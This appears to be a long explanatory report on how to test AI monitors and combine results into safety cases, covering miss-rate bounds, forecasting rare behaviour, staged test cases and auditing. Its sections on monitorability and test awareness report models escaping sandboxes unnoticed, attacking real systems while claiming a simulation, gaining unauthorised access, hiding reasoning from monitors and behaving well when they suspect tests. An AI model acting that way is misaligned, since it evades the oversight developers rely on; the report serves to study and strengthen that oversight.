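A system that has run for 100,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 100,000 without one, and about a one in 10,000 chance of lasting a billion hours. The same reasoning applies to test cases, so a monitor that has caught all 300 attacks in a test has only about an even chance of catching all of the next 300.

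In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* estimated how long a direct test would take. For a system that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion, the average time until the first failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait more than a million years on average with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would still be too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

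They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested on them quickly, because a short test can then cover a very long period of use. For a system that handles one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, the expected test time was 16 days. Testing a monitor can save time in the same way. At two attempts a year, the 598 cases needed for a 0.5% bound represent 299 years of attempts, but a team might run them in a week once it had built them. Testers can't take this shortcut with the earlier rarity claim of one harmful attempt in six million runs, which would take about 18 million runs without an attempt to support.

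Repairing a monitor after every miss doesn't remove the limit either. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system whose engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Common faults tend to appear first, so those that remain are rarer and each repair improves reliability less. A repair may also create a new fault, and any earlier perfect results came from the version before the repair.

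Using two monitors reduces the number of cases needed to support a very low miss rate, but only if testers can assume the monitors' misses are independent. If each monitor misses 1% of attacks and the misses are independent, both miss only one attack in 10,000, and testers could support each 1% claim with 299 cases. But some attacks are harder to spot than others. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of attacks are hard, and that each monitor catches every easy attack and independently misses 10% of the hard ones. Each monitor then still misses 1% overall, but both miss 0.1%, ten times as many as if all their misses were independent. Littlewood and Strigini expect separately written programs to fail together for this reason, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very low failure rates. Testers can measure how often both monitors miss the same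 attack, but that takes as many cases as testing a single monitor to the same standard.

Aircraft do get certified, because the engineers have other evidence. They examine the design and the code closely enough to be fairly confident that the software has no serious faults at all. Let *q* be the probability that it has none, and *f* the chance of failure in each hour if it has some. Rushby writes the probability of surviving *n* hours as

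*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

This never falls below *q*, however large *n* becomes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that someone who starts out 95% confident that a system has no faults can expect about ten more hours of safe operation for every hour of failure-free testing. The tests also only have to cover the near future, when few aircraft are flying, and experience from the first year can support the claim for the next.

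This approach doesn't transfer easily to an AI monitor. Nobody can inspect a language model's internal workings closely enough to conclude that it has no faults, and a monitor that has already missed some test cases has some. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting as little trust as possible in AI components and surrounding them with simpler systems that engineers can examine. This supports the earlier suggestion to restrict agents' file access to guard against the worst harms, although conventional controls need testing too.

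What testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence they want, so there is no universal number beyond which testing becomes useless. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied ever having proposed a fixed limit. By then, cheaper computing had made far larger tests possible, but it had also made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and scoring were right.

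### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test that records only catches and misses loses information about how easily the monitor caught each attack. Some catches may have been lucky, and these suggest where misses will appear in a larger sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the same idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict how often a model would misbehave across many more requests than they had tested.

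Jones and colleagues start from the fact that a language model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that the model usually refuses might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. This probability is tiny for most requests, so most of the risk comes from the few requests where it is highest. A larger sample of requests will tend to include some with higher probabilities.

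They found that the largest probabilities grow in a fairly regular way as the number of requests increases. Suppose the worst request in ten has an elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 100 about 10⁻⁶, so that the exponent shrinks by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter again for each further tenfold increase, the worst in 1,000 will be about 10^(−4.5), the worst in 10,000 about 10^(−3.4), and the worst in 100,000 about 10^(−2.5), or one in 340. A tester with 1,000 requests can measure the first three values and extrapolate to the other two.

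Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed a given score should form a roughly straight line when plotted against the score, for the highest scores. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

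To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

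The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very poor. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error this large made little practical difference, but a developer would not know in advance which forecasts to distrust. The method also gives no range of uncertainty, even though a line through ten points can change considerably with a different sample.

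Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when a model answers each of *n* requests once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

The chance that at least one request succeeds can be high even if no single request is likely to succeed, because small chances add up across many requests. With 1,000 test requests, the forecast of this chance was off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

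In another experiment, closer to how agents behave, Jones and colleagues gave a model up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were accurate, with an average error of 0.06 orders of magnitude. But, as they acknowledge, how a model answers an artificial question may have little to do with how it acts during a long task.

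The method could be adapted to monitors by running the monitor repeatedly on each staged attack to estimate its chance of missing that attack. If the monitor catches all 300 attacks in a single run, but repeated runs show that it catches a few of them only 70% of the time, a forecast could estimate the highest chance of a miss among 30,000 attacks. Repeated runs add little to an ordinary bound, but they would be valuable here because they reveal attacks that the monitor caught but might have missed. They would also take a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by reading the probability of one particular answer directly from the model, and they used repeated sampling only in a smaller experiment with 10,000 requests.

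The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones and that only their number changes. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users adapt their requests to the model. So, like the Good–Turing estimate, the method is better suited to accidents than to an agent that deliberately looks for the monitor's weaknesses.

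## Judging whether test results hold in real use

A miss rate, a confidence bound and a forecast all apply to attempts like the ones in the test. Developers want to know about the attempts their agents will make during real work, but they have no examples of those before deployment, so they test monitors on synthetic transcripts of agents causing harm. According to AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), showing that such transcripts represent real harmful activity is a difficult and unsolved problem.

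Griffin and colleagues define the quantity of interest as the probability that a monitor would fail to flag the transcript containing an agent's first dangerous action if a developer deployed that agent. The first dangerous action matters most because a developer that catches it can withdraw the agent. But it hasn't happened yet and may never happen, so testers can only estimate the probability using stand-ins for the action.

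The choice of stand-ins can matter more than anything else in the test. Griffin and colleagues measured miss rates from 0.2% to 23% for the same monitor, depending only on which stand-ins they used.

Chance does not explain the difference. The 95% range was 0 to 1.2% for the lowest miss rate and about 11% to 37% for the highest. Testing more cases would have narrowed both ranges but not brought them closer together. In the earlier four-step chain, where the other three success rates were 99%, 90% and 95%, the safeguards would stop 84% of attempts with a miss rate of 0.2%, and 65% with a miss rate of 23%.

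### How staged cases differ from real ones

Griffin and colleagues say their test cases differ from real dangerous behaviour in three ways. The test behaviour comes from a different source, it happens in a different environment, and the testers chose the harm in advance.

A staged attack comes from an agent following a tester's instructions, or from some other process that the developer will never deploy. Even if the underlying model is the same, the transcript may be one it would almost never produce under its ordinary instructions. The transcript may also contain traces of how the testers made it. For example, an agent sometimes repeats the testers' wording, and a monitor that reacts to this wording will look better than it is. Griffin and colleagues also saw traces that made the monitor more lenient, so testers can't assume that traces always make the monitor look better.

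To avoid damaging real systems, testers build a safe copy, which may not resemble the environment where the agent will work. For one set of attacks, the monitor's miss rate was 20.8% in one simulated environment and 0.2% in another. This gap probably overstates the effect of the environment, since the testers had developed those attacks in the first one, but it shows that a miss rate from one environment may be a poor guide to the rate in another.

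Finally, testers choose a harm in advance and count the transcripts in which the agent achieves it, but a real agent might do something that nobody listed. Anthropic had this problem with its tests of model behaviour. In four incidents, its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Its tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope.

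Fixing one mismatch between a test and real use does not fix the others. Even if testers could get the agent to misbehave under its ordinary instructions, the environment would still be artificial, and they would still be counting only the harms they had thought of.

Testers can correct for one simple kind of difference, which is that real attempts may contain the same types of case in different proportions. If *qᵢ* is the share of real attempts that belong to type *i*, and *mᵢ* is the monitor's miss rate on that type, then

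miss rate in real use = Σ *qᵢmᵢ*.

In the earlier grid of 200 invented cases, the monitor missed none of the cases that were short and obvious, 7% of those that were short and subtle, 4% of those that were long and obvious, and 33% of those that were long and subtle. It missed 5% overall. If half of real attempts were long and subtle, 10% were short and obvious, and 20% were of each of the other two types, it would miss about 19%.

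This correction requires the real proportions, which nobody knows before deployment. Testers can instead try several plausible mixtures and report the worst result. The correction also assumes that *mᵢ* is the same in the test as in real use. The mismatches make that doubtful, because a long, subtle attack staged for a test may be easier or harder to spot than a real one.

### The missing argument

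A miss rate from staged cases therefore needs what Griffin and colleagues call a legitimacy argument, an explicit reason why results on artificial test cases are evidence about real use. In the short safety case for coding agents, this argument was a single clause stating that the staged attempts resemble what an agent would really try. A reader who doubts this has no reasoning or evidence to examine. A better argument would list the known differences between the staged and real cases, and give evidence about whether each one raises or lowers the miss rate, and by how much.

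If different ways of producing test cases give very different miss rates, a developer claiming a low rate has to explain why the high ones don't apply to real use. In this study, someone claiming a true rate near 0.5% would have to show that the simplest test cases were more realistic than the ones that produced 23%.

If all the results are similar, the developer has to show that no other reasonable set of cases would have given a much higher miss rate. This is hard to show. Griffin and colleagues made little progress against the monitor for several weeks before their measured miss rates rose. A team with a smaller budget might have stopped during those weeks and truthfully reported that several attempts to beat the monitor had failed.

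Developers usually argue that their results will hold in real use because the test was deliberately harsh. Engineers reason similarly when they load a bridge with far more weight than it is expected to carry. By this argument, a monitor that catches attacks more skilful than any the agent is likely to try should catch the real ones too, and the extra difficulty should make up for the testers' mistakes.

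Griffin and colleagues see two problems with relying on a test being harsher than real use. When a harsh test produces a high miss rate, the developer can dismiss the result as unrealistic, and this gets easier as the test gets harsher. But if the testers make milder choices, it is hard to show that the test was harsh at all, so a low miss rate tends to be weak evidence that the monitor will work in real use.

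The first problem seems easier to fix. Before running the test, the developer can write down how much time and access the testers will have and what it will do at each miss rate. For example, it might commit to keeping agents away from released software if the rate exceeds 5%. The developer could still break that commitment, but would have to do so openly.

The second problem is worse because a monitor test can be harsh in one respect and mild in another, whereas adding weight always makes a bridge test harsher. Griffin and colleagues put a lot of effort into their attacks, but their agent was less capable than the monitor. A leading developer's agents are usually at least as capable as the monitors watching them. Griffin and colleagues also describe their environments as limited in realism and variety. Nobody knows whether the extra effort outweighed the weaker agent, so even 23% may not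 be an upper limit for that monitor when it watches a stronger agent.

A harsh test is still useful for finding weaknesses. If a monitor misses 23% of attacks in the test, its developer can work on stopping the attacks that got through without knowing how common they will be in real use. The result is much weaker support for a claim such as "the monitor will miss no more than 5% of attempts".

### Newer agents are harder to monitor

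Even a perfect legitimacy argument would apply only to the agent the developer had in mind. An agent is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch its misbehavior. OpenAI calls this a "two-sided property" because it depends on both the agent and the monitor. An unchanged monitor can therefore become less effective if the agents it watches change.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked this when testing new models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in AISI's technical report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings for a wider audience, and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures.

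One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any reasoning. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning can't check steps the agent leaves out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model.

In another experiment, researchers told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the result shows that they can do this, but AISI had no data on how often they do it in real work.

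The experiment closest to a monitor test asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model AISI tested, which it identified only by a code name, succeeded undetected in 32% of attempts.

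The 45% is the share of attempts that both succeeded and went unnoticed, so it differs from the monitor's miss rate. It could rise because the agent got better at escaping or the monitor got worse at noticing. It also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so Mythos 5.2 got out unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the exits that required the most complicated actions. A developer with a stronger sandbox, or a monitor that also reads reasoning, might therefore do considerably better.

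The direction of the change still seems clear, because developers have reported similar trends. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with OpenAI's earlier models. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it acts. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind acknowledged a decline for Gemini 4 Argon. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

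### Agents that suspect a test

Agents may also behave differently when they think someone is testing them. In one of AISI's tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was in an evaluation, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act on it, using tools that read their internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results for Mythos 5.2. A judging model concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Anthropic models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour,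 or even in which direction.

A simple equation shows why the direction matters. Let *s* be the share of runs in which an agent suspects a test, *a* its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *b* its rate in the others. Then

overall rate of misbehaviour = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves once in 1,000 runs when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, it will misbehave in one test run in 25,000. If it suspects a test in only 20% of real runs, it will misbehave in one real run in 1,250, or 20 times as often.

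If the agent were equally suspicious in tests and in real work, the test result would be accurate, however suspicious the agent was. So a developer can't correct a test result with only a figure such as 96% or 43%. The developer also needs to know *a*, *b* and how often the agent suspects a test in real work.

A clean result is also less informative if the agent suspects it is being tested. AISI found that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being evaluated. If 1,000 such runs contained no sabotage, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the sabotage rate. But if the agent suspected a test in 96% of the runs, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.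 The upper bound on sabotage in that case is 7.2%. This is a worst case, but the developer can't tell how close it is to the truth without estimating *a* and *b*.

Agents can also behave worse when they think they are in a simulation. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. In a simulated version of the exercise that Anthropic built later, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30%. The newer models always correctly stated first that the environment was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

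Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model mentions a simulation. They ran Mythos 5 in simulated copies of a separate incident, in which it had tried to attack real people during one of AISI's own evaluations. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results for models from other developers.

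This recommendation seems right. An agent that mistakes the real world for a simulation will behave as it would in a simulation, and Mythos 5 did this. When an agent suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour deserves more doubt than its bad behaviour, because it has an obvious reason to behave well for an examiner.

A developer can estimate the effect by running the same task with and without signs of a test and comparing the results. Anthropic did something similar with the Mythos 5 incident, restarting the model from points in the original transcript after editing the evidence available to it. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In that situation, at least, the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation had little influence on its actions.

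In a monitor test, the testers tell the agent to attack, so any suspicion that it is being tested affects how it attacks more than whether it attacks. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn that a monitor is watching. A test that doesn't tell the agent about the monitor could therefore be too easy, because the agent writes more reasoning for the monitor to read than it would in real use. Testers should give the agent the same information about monitoring that it will have when deployed. The monitor may also distort the results, since it might recognise a staged transcript and examine it more strictly than ordinary work.

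### Rerunning monitors on past incidents

Once agents are in use, a developer can check its test results against real behaviour. The quickest way is to run the current monitor on records of known incidents. Anthropic did this in September 2026 and found that its new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, while its new offline monitors of agents' reasoning would have caught all but one of the incidents.

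Past incidents are too few to give a precise miss rate. A monitor that missed one of three incidents could have a true miss rate as high as 86% at 95% confidence. The incidents also come from older agents, and Griffin and colleagues point out that a previous model's natural behaviour is still a stand-in for a new model's behaviour.

Minor misbehaviour provides more real examples for testing monitors. AISI built a monitor to find models that cheat in its evaluations, and estimated the monitor's miss rate using real examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some cases.

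When a safeguard is tested on a past incident, a failure is more informative than a success because it reveals a weakness that agents have already reached without help from testers.

### Auditing transcripts that nobody flagged

To find unknown misses, reviewers have to read transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. The rule of three applies again here. If a share *p* of unflagged transcripts contains a missed harm, a random sample needs about 3/*p* transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one such transcript. If the share is one in 500,000, reviewers have to read about 1.5 million transcripts.

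That rate is not unusually low. The imaginary monitor at the start caught 18 of the 20 harmful transcripts in a million and missed two, which is one in 500,000. At ten minutes each, auditing 1.5 million transcripts would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people. If they found nothing, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than two harmful transcripts in a million. Since it catches about 18 in a million, its miss rate would be at most about 10%. A test with 29 staged cases and no misses gives the same bound. The audit takes far more work because almost all the transcripts are harmless, but they come from real use, so the developer doesn't have to argue that they resemble it.

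In practice a model has to read most of the sample, and it will miss some harms too. If it recognises only half of the harms that got past the monitor, the sample has to double to three million, and if it recognises none of them, no sample is large enough. The auditing model should therefore have more time or information than the monitor had, and ideally be a different model.

Reviewers can also look first where misses are most likely. Suppose that 100 million unflagged transcripts contain 200 missed harms, and that half of these are in the million transcripts with the highest suspicion scores below the threshold. The rate in that group is one in 10,000, so auditing 30,000 of them gives a 95% chance of finding a miss. Random sampling from all 100 million would take about 50 times as many audits. But auditing only the high scores provides no information about the other 99 million transcripts,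 and the harms that the monitor rates as completely innocent are probably the ones it is worst at recognizing. Even if reviewers also audited 30,000 of those 99 million and found nothing, the 95% upper bound would still be about 9,900 missed harms among them. Concentrating on high scores is therefore a good way to find misses, but estimating the miss rate also requires sampling the rest heavily.

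Anthropic's search for incidents shows that developers can search transcripts at large scale, but can miss incidents if they leave out relevant transcripts. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed that models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no other incident of similar or worse severity.

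The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is a sensible check. But finding four out of four is compatible with missing up to 53% of such incidents, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the search. The first pass would also have discarded any harm that didn't involve the internet. The result is fairly good evidence that there were few other incidents of the same kind, but very little evidence about other kinds.

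### Comparing two monitors

Testers can estimate how many harmful cases two monitors both missed by comparing which cases each one caught in the same transcripts. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by catching some fish, marking and releasing them, and counting how many in the next catch have marks.

Suppose that one monitor finds 40 real cases, another finds 30, and 24 of these are the same.

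| | Second monitor catches | Second monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| **First monitor catches** | 24 | 16 |
| **First monitor misses** | 6 | Unknown |

The second monitor caught 24 of the 40 cases that the first one found, or 60%. If it also catches 60% of all cases, its 30 catches are 60% of the total, so the total is about 50:

40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together the monitors found 46 (40 + 30 − 24) of the estimated 50 cases, so about four escaped both. The first monitor missed about 20% of the cases and the second about 40%. People had to confirm every flag to get these figures, but they didn't have to audit millions of transcripts. Unconfirmed false alarms would inflate the estimated total, because two monitors seldom make the same random mistake, so false alarms would raise each monitor's count but rarely the overlap.

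The estimate is uncertain because the counts are small. A standard 95% range for the total runs from 46, the number already found, to about 55, so between zero and about nine cases may have been missed.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the monitors' misses are unrelated. If both find the same cases easy and the same cases hard, they will overlap more than they should, and the estimate will be too low. The missing number in the table is

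θ × (16 × 6) / 24 = 4θ,

where θ, the odds ratio, measures how strongly the two monitors' catches go together. When they are unrelated, θ is 1 and four cases escaped. If the odds that the second monitor catches a case are five times as high for cases that the first caught as for cases that it missed, θ is 5. Then 20 cases escaped, the total is 66, and the first monitor's miss rate is 39%.

The developer can't calculate θ from these counts because that requires the unknown number in the table. It can only report the estimate for several assumed values of θ. In the extreme case, some harms are invisible to both monitors, and the developer can't work out how many from the overlap, however large it is.

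OpenAI's check in March 2026 is a comparison of this kind, with employees as the second monitor. OpenAI's monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, so the formula gives an estimate of zero missed cases. That estimate depends on the assumption that the monitor's misses are unrelated to the employees'.

Using two very different monitors makes the estimate more believable. One might read only the agent's actions and the other only its reasoning, or one might be a conventional security tool with no language model. Two copies of one model with slightly different instructions would probably share most of their blind spots. Shared blind spots are also a problem when a developer relies on several safeguards to back each other up. A third source, such as a random audit, also helps. If the two monitors tend to catch the same cases among those the audit finds, the developer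 has direct evidence that θ is above 1.

### When to test again

A test result should no longer count as evidence when the agent, the monitor or the setting changes so much that the old test cases don't represent the new situation. The safety case should list these changes in advance, so that nobody has to argue about them when people are waiting to use a new model.

| What changed | Examples | What the developer has to redo |
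|---|---|---|
| The agent | A new model, further training, new tools or permissions, memory that lasts between sessions | Stage new attempts with the new agent |
| The monitor | A new model, new instructions, a different threshold, less access to the agent's reasoning | Rerun it on saved transcripts, then on new held-out cases |
| The setting | A new kind of task, more sensitive systems, much longer sessions, agents working together | Build cases in the new setting and collect harmless transcripts from it |
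| The evidence | A real harm that the monitor missed, or new test cases with a much higher miss rate | Revise the legitimacy argument and add cases of that kind |

A change to the monitor takes the least work to retest, because the new monitor can read the saved transcripts, unless the monitor can interrupt the agent or the agent knows about it. A change to the agent takes more work, because the saved transcripts show what the old agent did. Developers change the agent most often, and the AISI results apply most directly to this kind of change. A monitor's miss rate on earlier agents should not have counted as evidence about GPT-6 Astra, particularly if the monitor relied on reading those agents' reasoning.

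*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers regularly publish a small set of indicators of how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. This would let outsiders see when an old result no longer holds. Now they often have to wait for the developer to mention it.

Some developers update their models so often that a full retest each time is unrealistic, but a short check can still reveal a large deterioration. Suppose a monitor has a miss rate of 5%, and testers run 50 new attempts after each update and order a full retest if the monitor misses six or more. If nothing has changed, they will order a retest about 4% of the time. If the miss rate has risen to 20%, they will order one 95% of the time, but if it has risen to 10%, only 38% of the time. A few small deteriorations in a row could therefore pass unnoticed, so the developer should compare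 each result with the last full test and schedule another full test after a fixed number of updates. Until a full test is complete, the developer can keep the old agent on the most sensitive work.

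## Combining the evidence into a safety case

A developer that has tested its safeguards has a count of the sessions its monitor judged, a miss rate on staged attempts, a score for its reviewers and a record of how quickly people respond. To build a safety case, the developer has to combine these results into one claim about how much harm gets through, and state what would make that claim false.

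### From four results to one claim

The earlier chain stopped about 80% of attempts, a figure calculated by multiplying four average success rates. A safety case should instead use the lowest rate that each test supports. The table shows this for an imaginary company, with 95% confidence bounds for the three rates that come from samples.

| Step | Result | Rate the case can use | Assumption to record |
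|---|---|---|---|
| A working monitor receives the activity | Verdicts exist for 99% of sessions in the server records | 99% | Attempts follow the same routes as ordinary work |
| The monitor flags the harm | 190 of 200 staged attempts | 91.7% | Staged attempts are about as hard to spot as real ones |
| The reviewer judges correctly | 90 of 100 flagged attempts | 83.6% | Reviewers could not tell which flags came from a test |
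| The response comes in time | 57 of 60 drills | 87.6% | Real harm takes at least as long as the drills allowed |

Multiplying the rates in the third column gives about 66%, so this company can't claim 80%. Its confidence in the 66% is also lower than 95%. Each of the three bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. To be 95% confident in the combined claim, the company would have to calculate each bound at about 98.3% confidence, which would push the claim below 66%. (Multiplying bounds is somewhat pessimistic, because the three true rates are unlikely to be at their lowest values all at once.)

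The assumptions can matter more than the sampling error. If coverage of sensitive sessions were 80%, as in the earlier example, the combined rate would fall to 54% with the other results unchanged. An assumption that appears only in an appendix is easy to forget, so it is better to write each one into the safety case as a claim, with its own evidence and a named person who has to report when it stops being true.

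### A worked safety case for misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete argument of this kind. It covers people who misuse an AI assistant, but much of its structure also applies to agents that misbehave.

The example is a hypothetical assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a threshold *T* of expected harm, measured for example in deaths or dollars a year. A simplified version of the argument follows.

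| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant can add serious risk of this kind only by helping novices along one known pathway | Experts' assessment of tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities |
| The tests do not overstate how well the safeguards work | A skilled, well-paid red team, and experts' judgement that its requests represent what real users would ask |
| The developer will correct the problem within a month of seeing risk approach *T* | The developer's written policies |
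| If the safeguards suddenly stopped working, risk would stay below *T* for at least a month | Simulations, and experts' judgement that their assumptions are cautious |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's written policies, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove them |

The red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each member spends getting past the safeguards. A separate team measures how much time a banned user would lose. These tests measure delay rather than a miss rate because most safeguards against misuse work by making the attempt too slow or tiresome to finish.

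An "uplift model" then converts the delay into harm:

yearly harm = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the average damage from a success. The integral is the average chance of success, where *p*(*t*) is the chance for someone who spends time *t* on an attempt and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards change *p*(*t*). Without them, an attempt that needs 60 requests at three a day takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success, and many novices will have given up by then.

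Suppose, with invented figures, that novices make five attempts a year and a success does $1 billion of damage. The average chance of success is 0.1% with no assistant, 0.5% with an unprotected one and 0.15% with a protected one. The unprotected assistant adds $20 million of expected harm a year, and the protected one adds $2.5 million. If *T* is $5 million, the developer can release the protected assistant.

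This conversion seems to be the weakest part of the argument. The red team measures the delay, but experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and people's patience. If novices make 15 attempts a year instead of five, the protected assistant adds $7.5 million in damage and fails, even though the test results are the same. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to its details.

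The claim about response time is better supported, at least for slow harms. In one simulation, a method that defeats all the safeguards suddenly becomes available, but risk takes three months to pass the threshold because a novice needs months to make use of the help. A developer that responds within one month is therefore quick enough. Clymer and colleagues leave open the question of faster harms, which include much of what a coding agent could do, such as deleting a database. For those harms, the developer needs a control measure that works without waiting for anyone to respond.

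The last claim, that the safeguards will stay in place, has little evidence behind it. The example considers whether an outsider might remove them, but relies on the developer's policies to show that the developer itself will keep them running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026, even though nobody had defeated them. A regular count of monitored activity would be much better evidence for this claim than a policy.

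### Safeguards that miss the same attacks

A developer with a weak monitor may add a second one and multiply the two miss rates. If each monitor misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. In general, if each has a miss rate *p* and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With a correlation of 0.5, both monitors miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of attacks. The second monitor roughly halves the number of missed attacks, whereas the developer expected it to cut them by 90%.

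The developer can avoid guessing the correlation by running both monitors on the same cases and counting the attacks that neither flags. Suppose each monitor misses 20 of 200 staged attacks, and 11 of the attacks are missed by both. The 95% bound on their joint miss rate is about 9%, compared with about 14% for either monitor alone. Squaring the 14% would give a bound of 2%, which the test doesn't support.

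The monitors' misses can also be negatively correlated. If the second monitor is especially good at catching the attacks the first one misses, the pair can miss less than 1% of attacks. So it may be better to add a mediocre monitor with different weaknesses than an excellent one with the same weaknesses.

Clymer and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because their red team faces nearly all the safeguards at once, so its results already include any weaknesses that the safeguards share. Their approach is a good model for agents too. The four-step chain has the same problem, since a tired reviewer may also dismiss an attack subtle enough to get a low suspicion score. A few staged attempts that run from the agent's first action to the final response would show whether multiplying the separate rates gives too high a figure.

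### How a better agent can make a monitor worse

A monitor's miss rate also depends on the system it watches. For example, a system might create 100 hazards a year, of which its monitor catches 90%, leaving 10 accidents. An improved version creates only 20 hazards, but they are harder to recognise and the monitor catches only 40% of them. That leaves 12 accidents, so the monitored system is slightly more dangerous even though it creates a fifth as many hazards. The monitor would have to catch at least half of the new hazards to keep accidents from rising.

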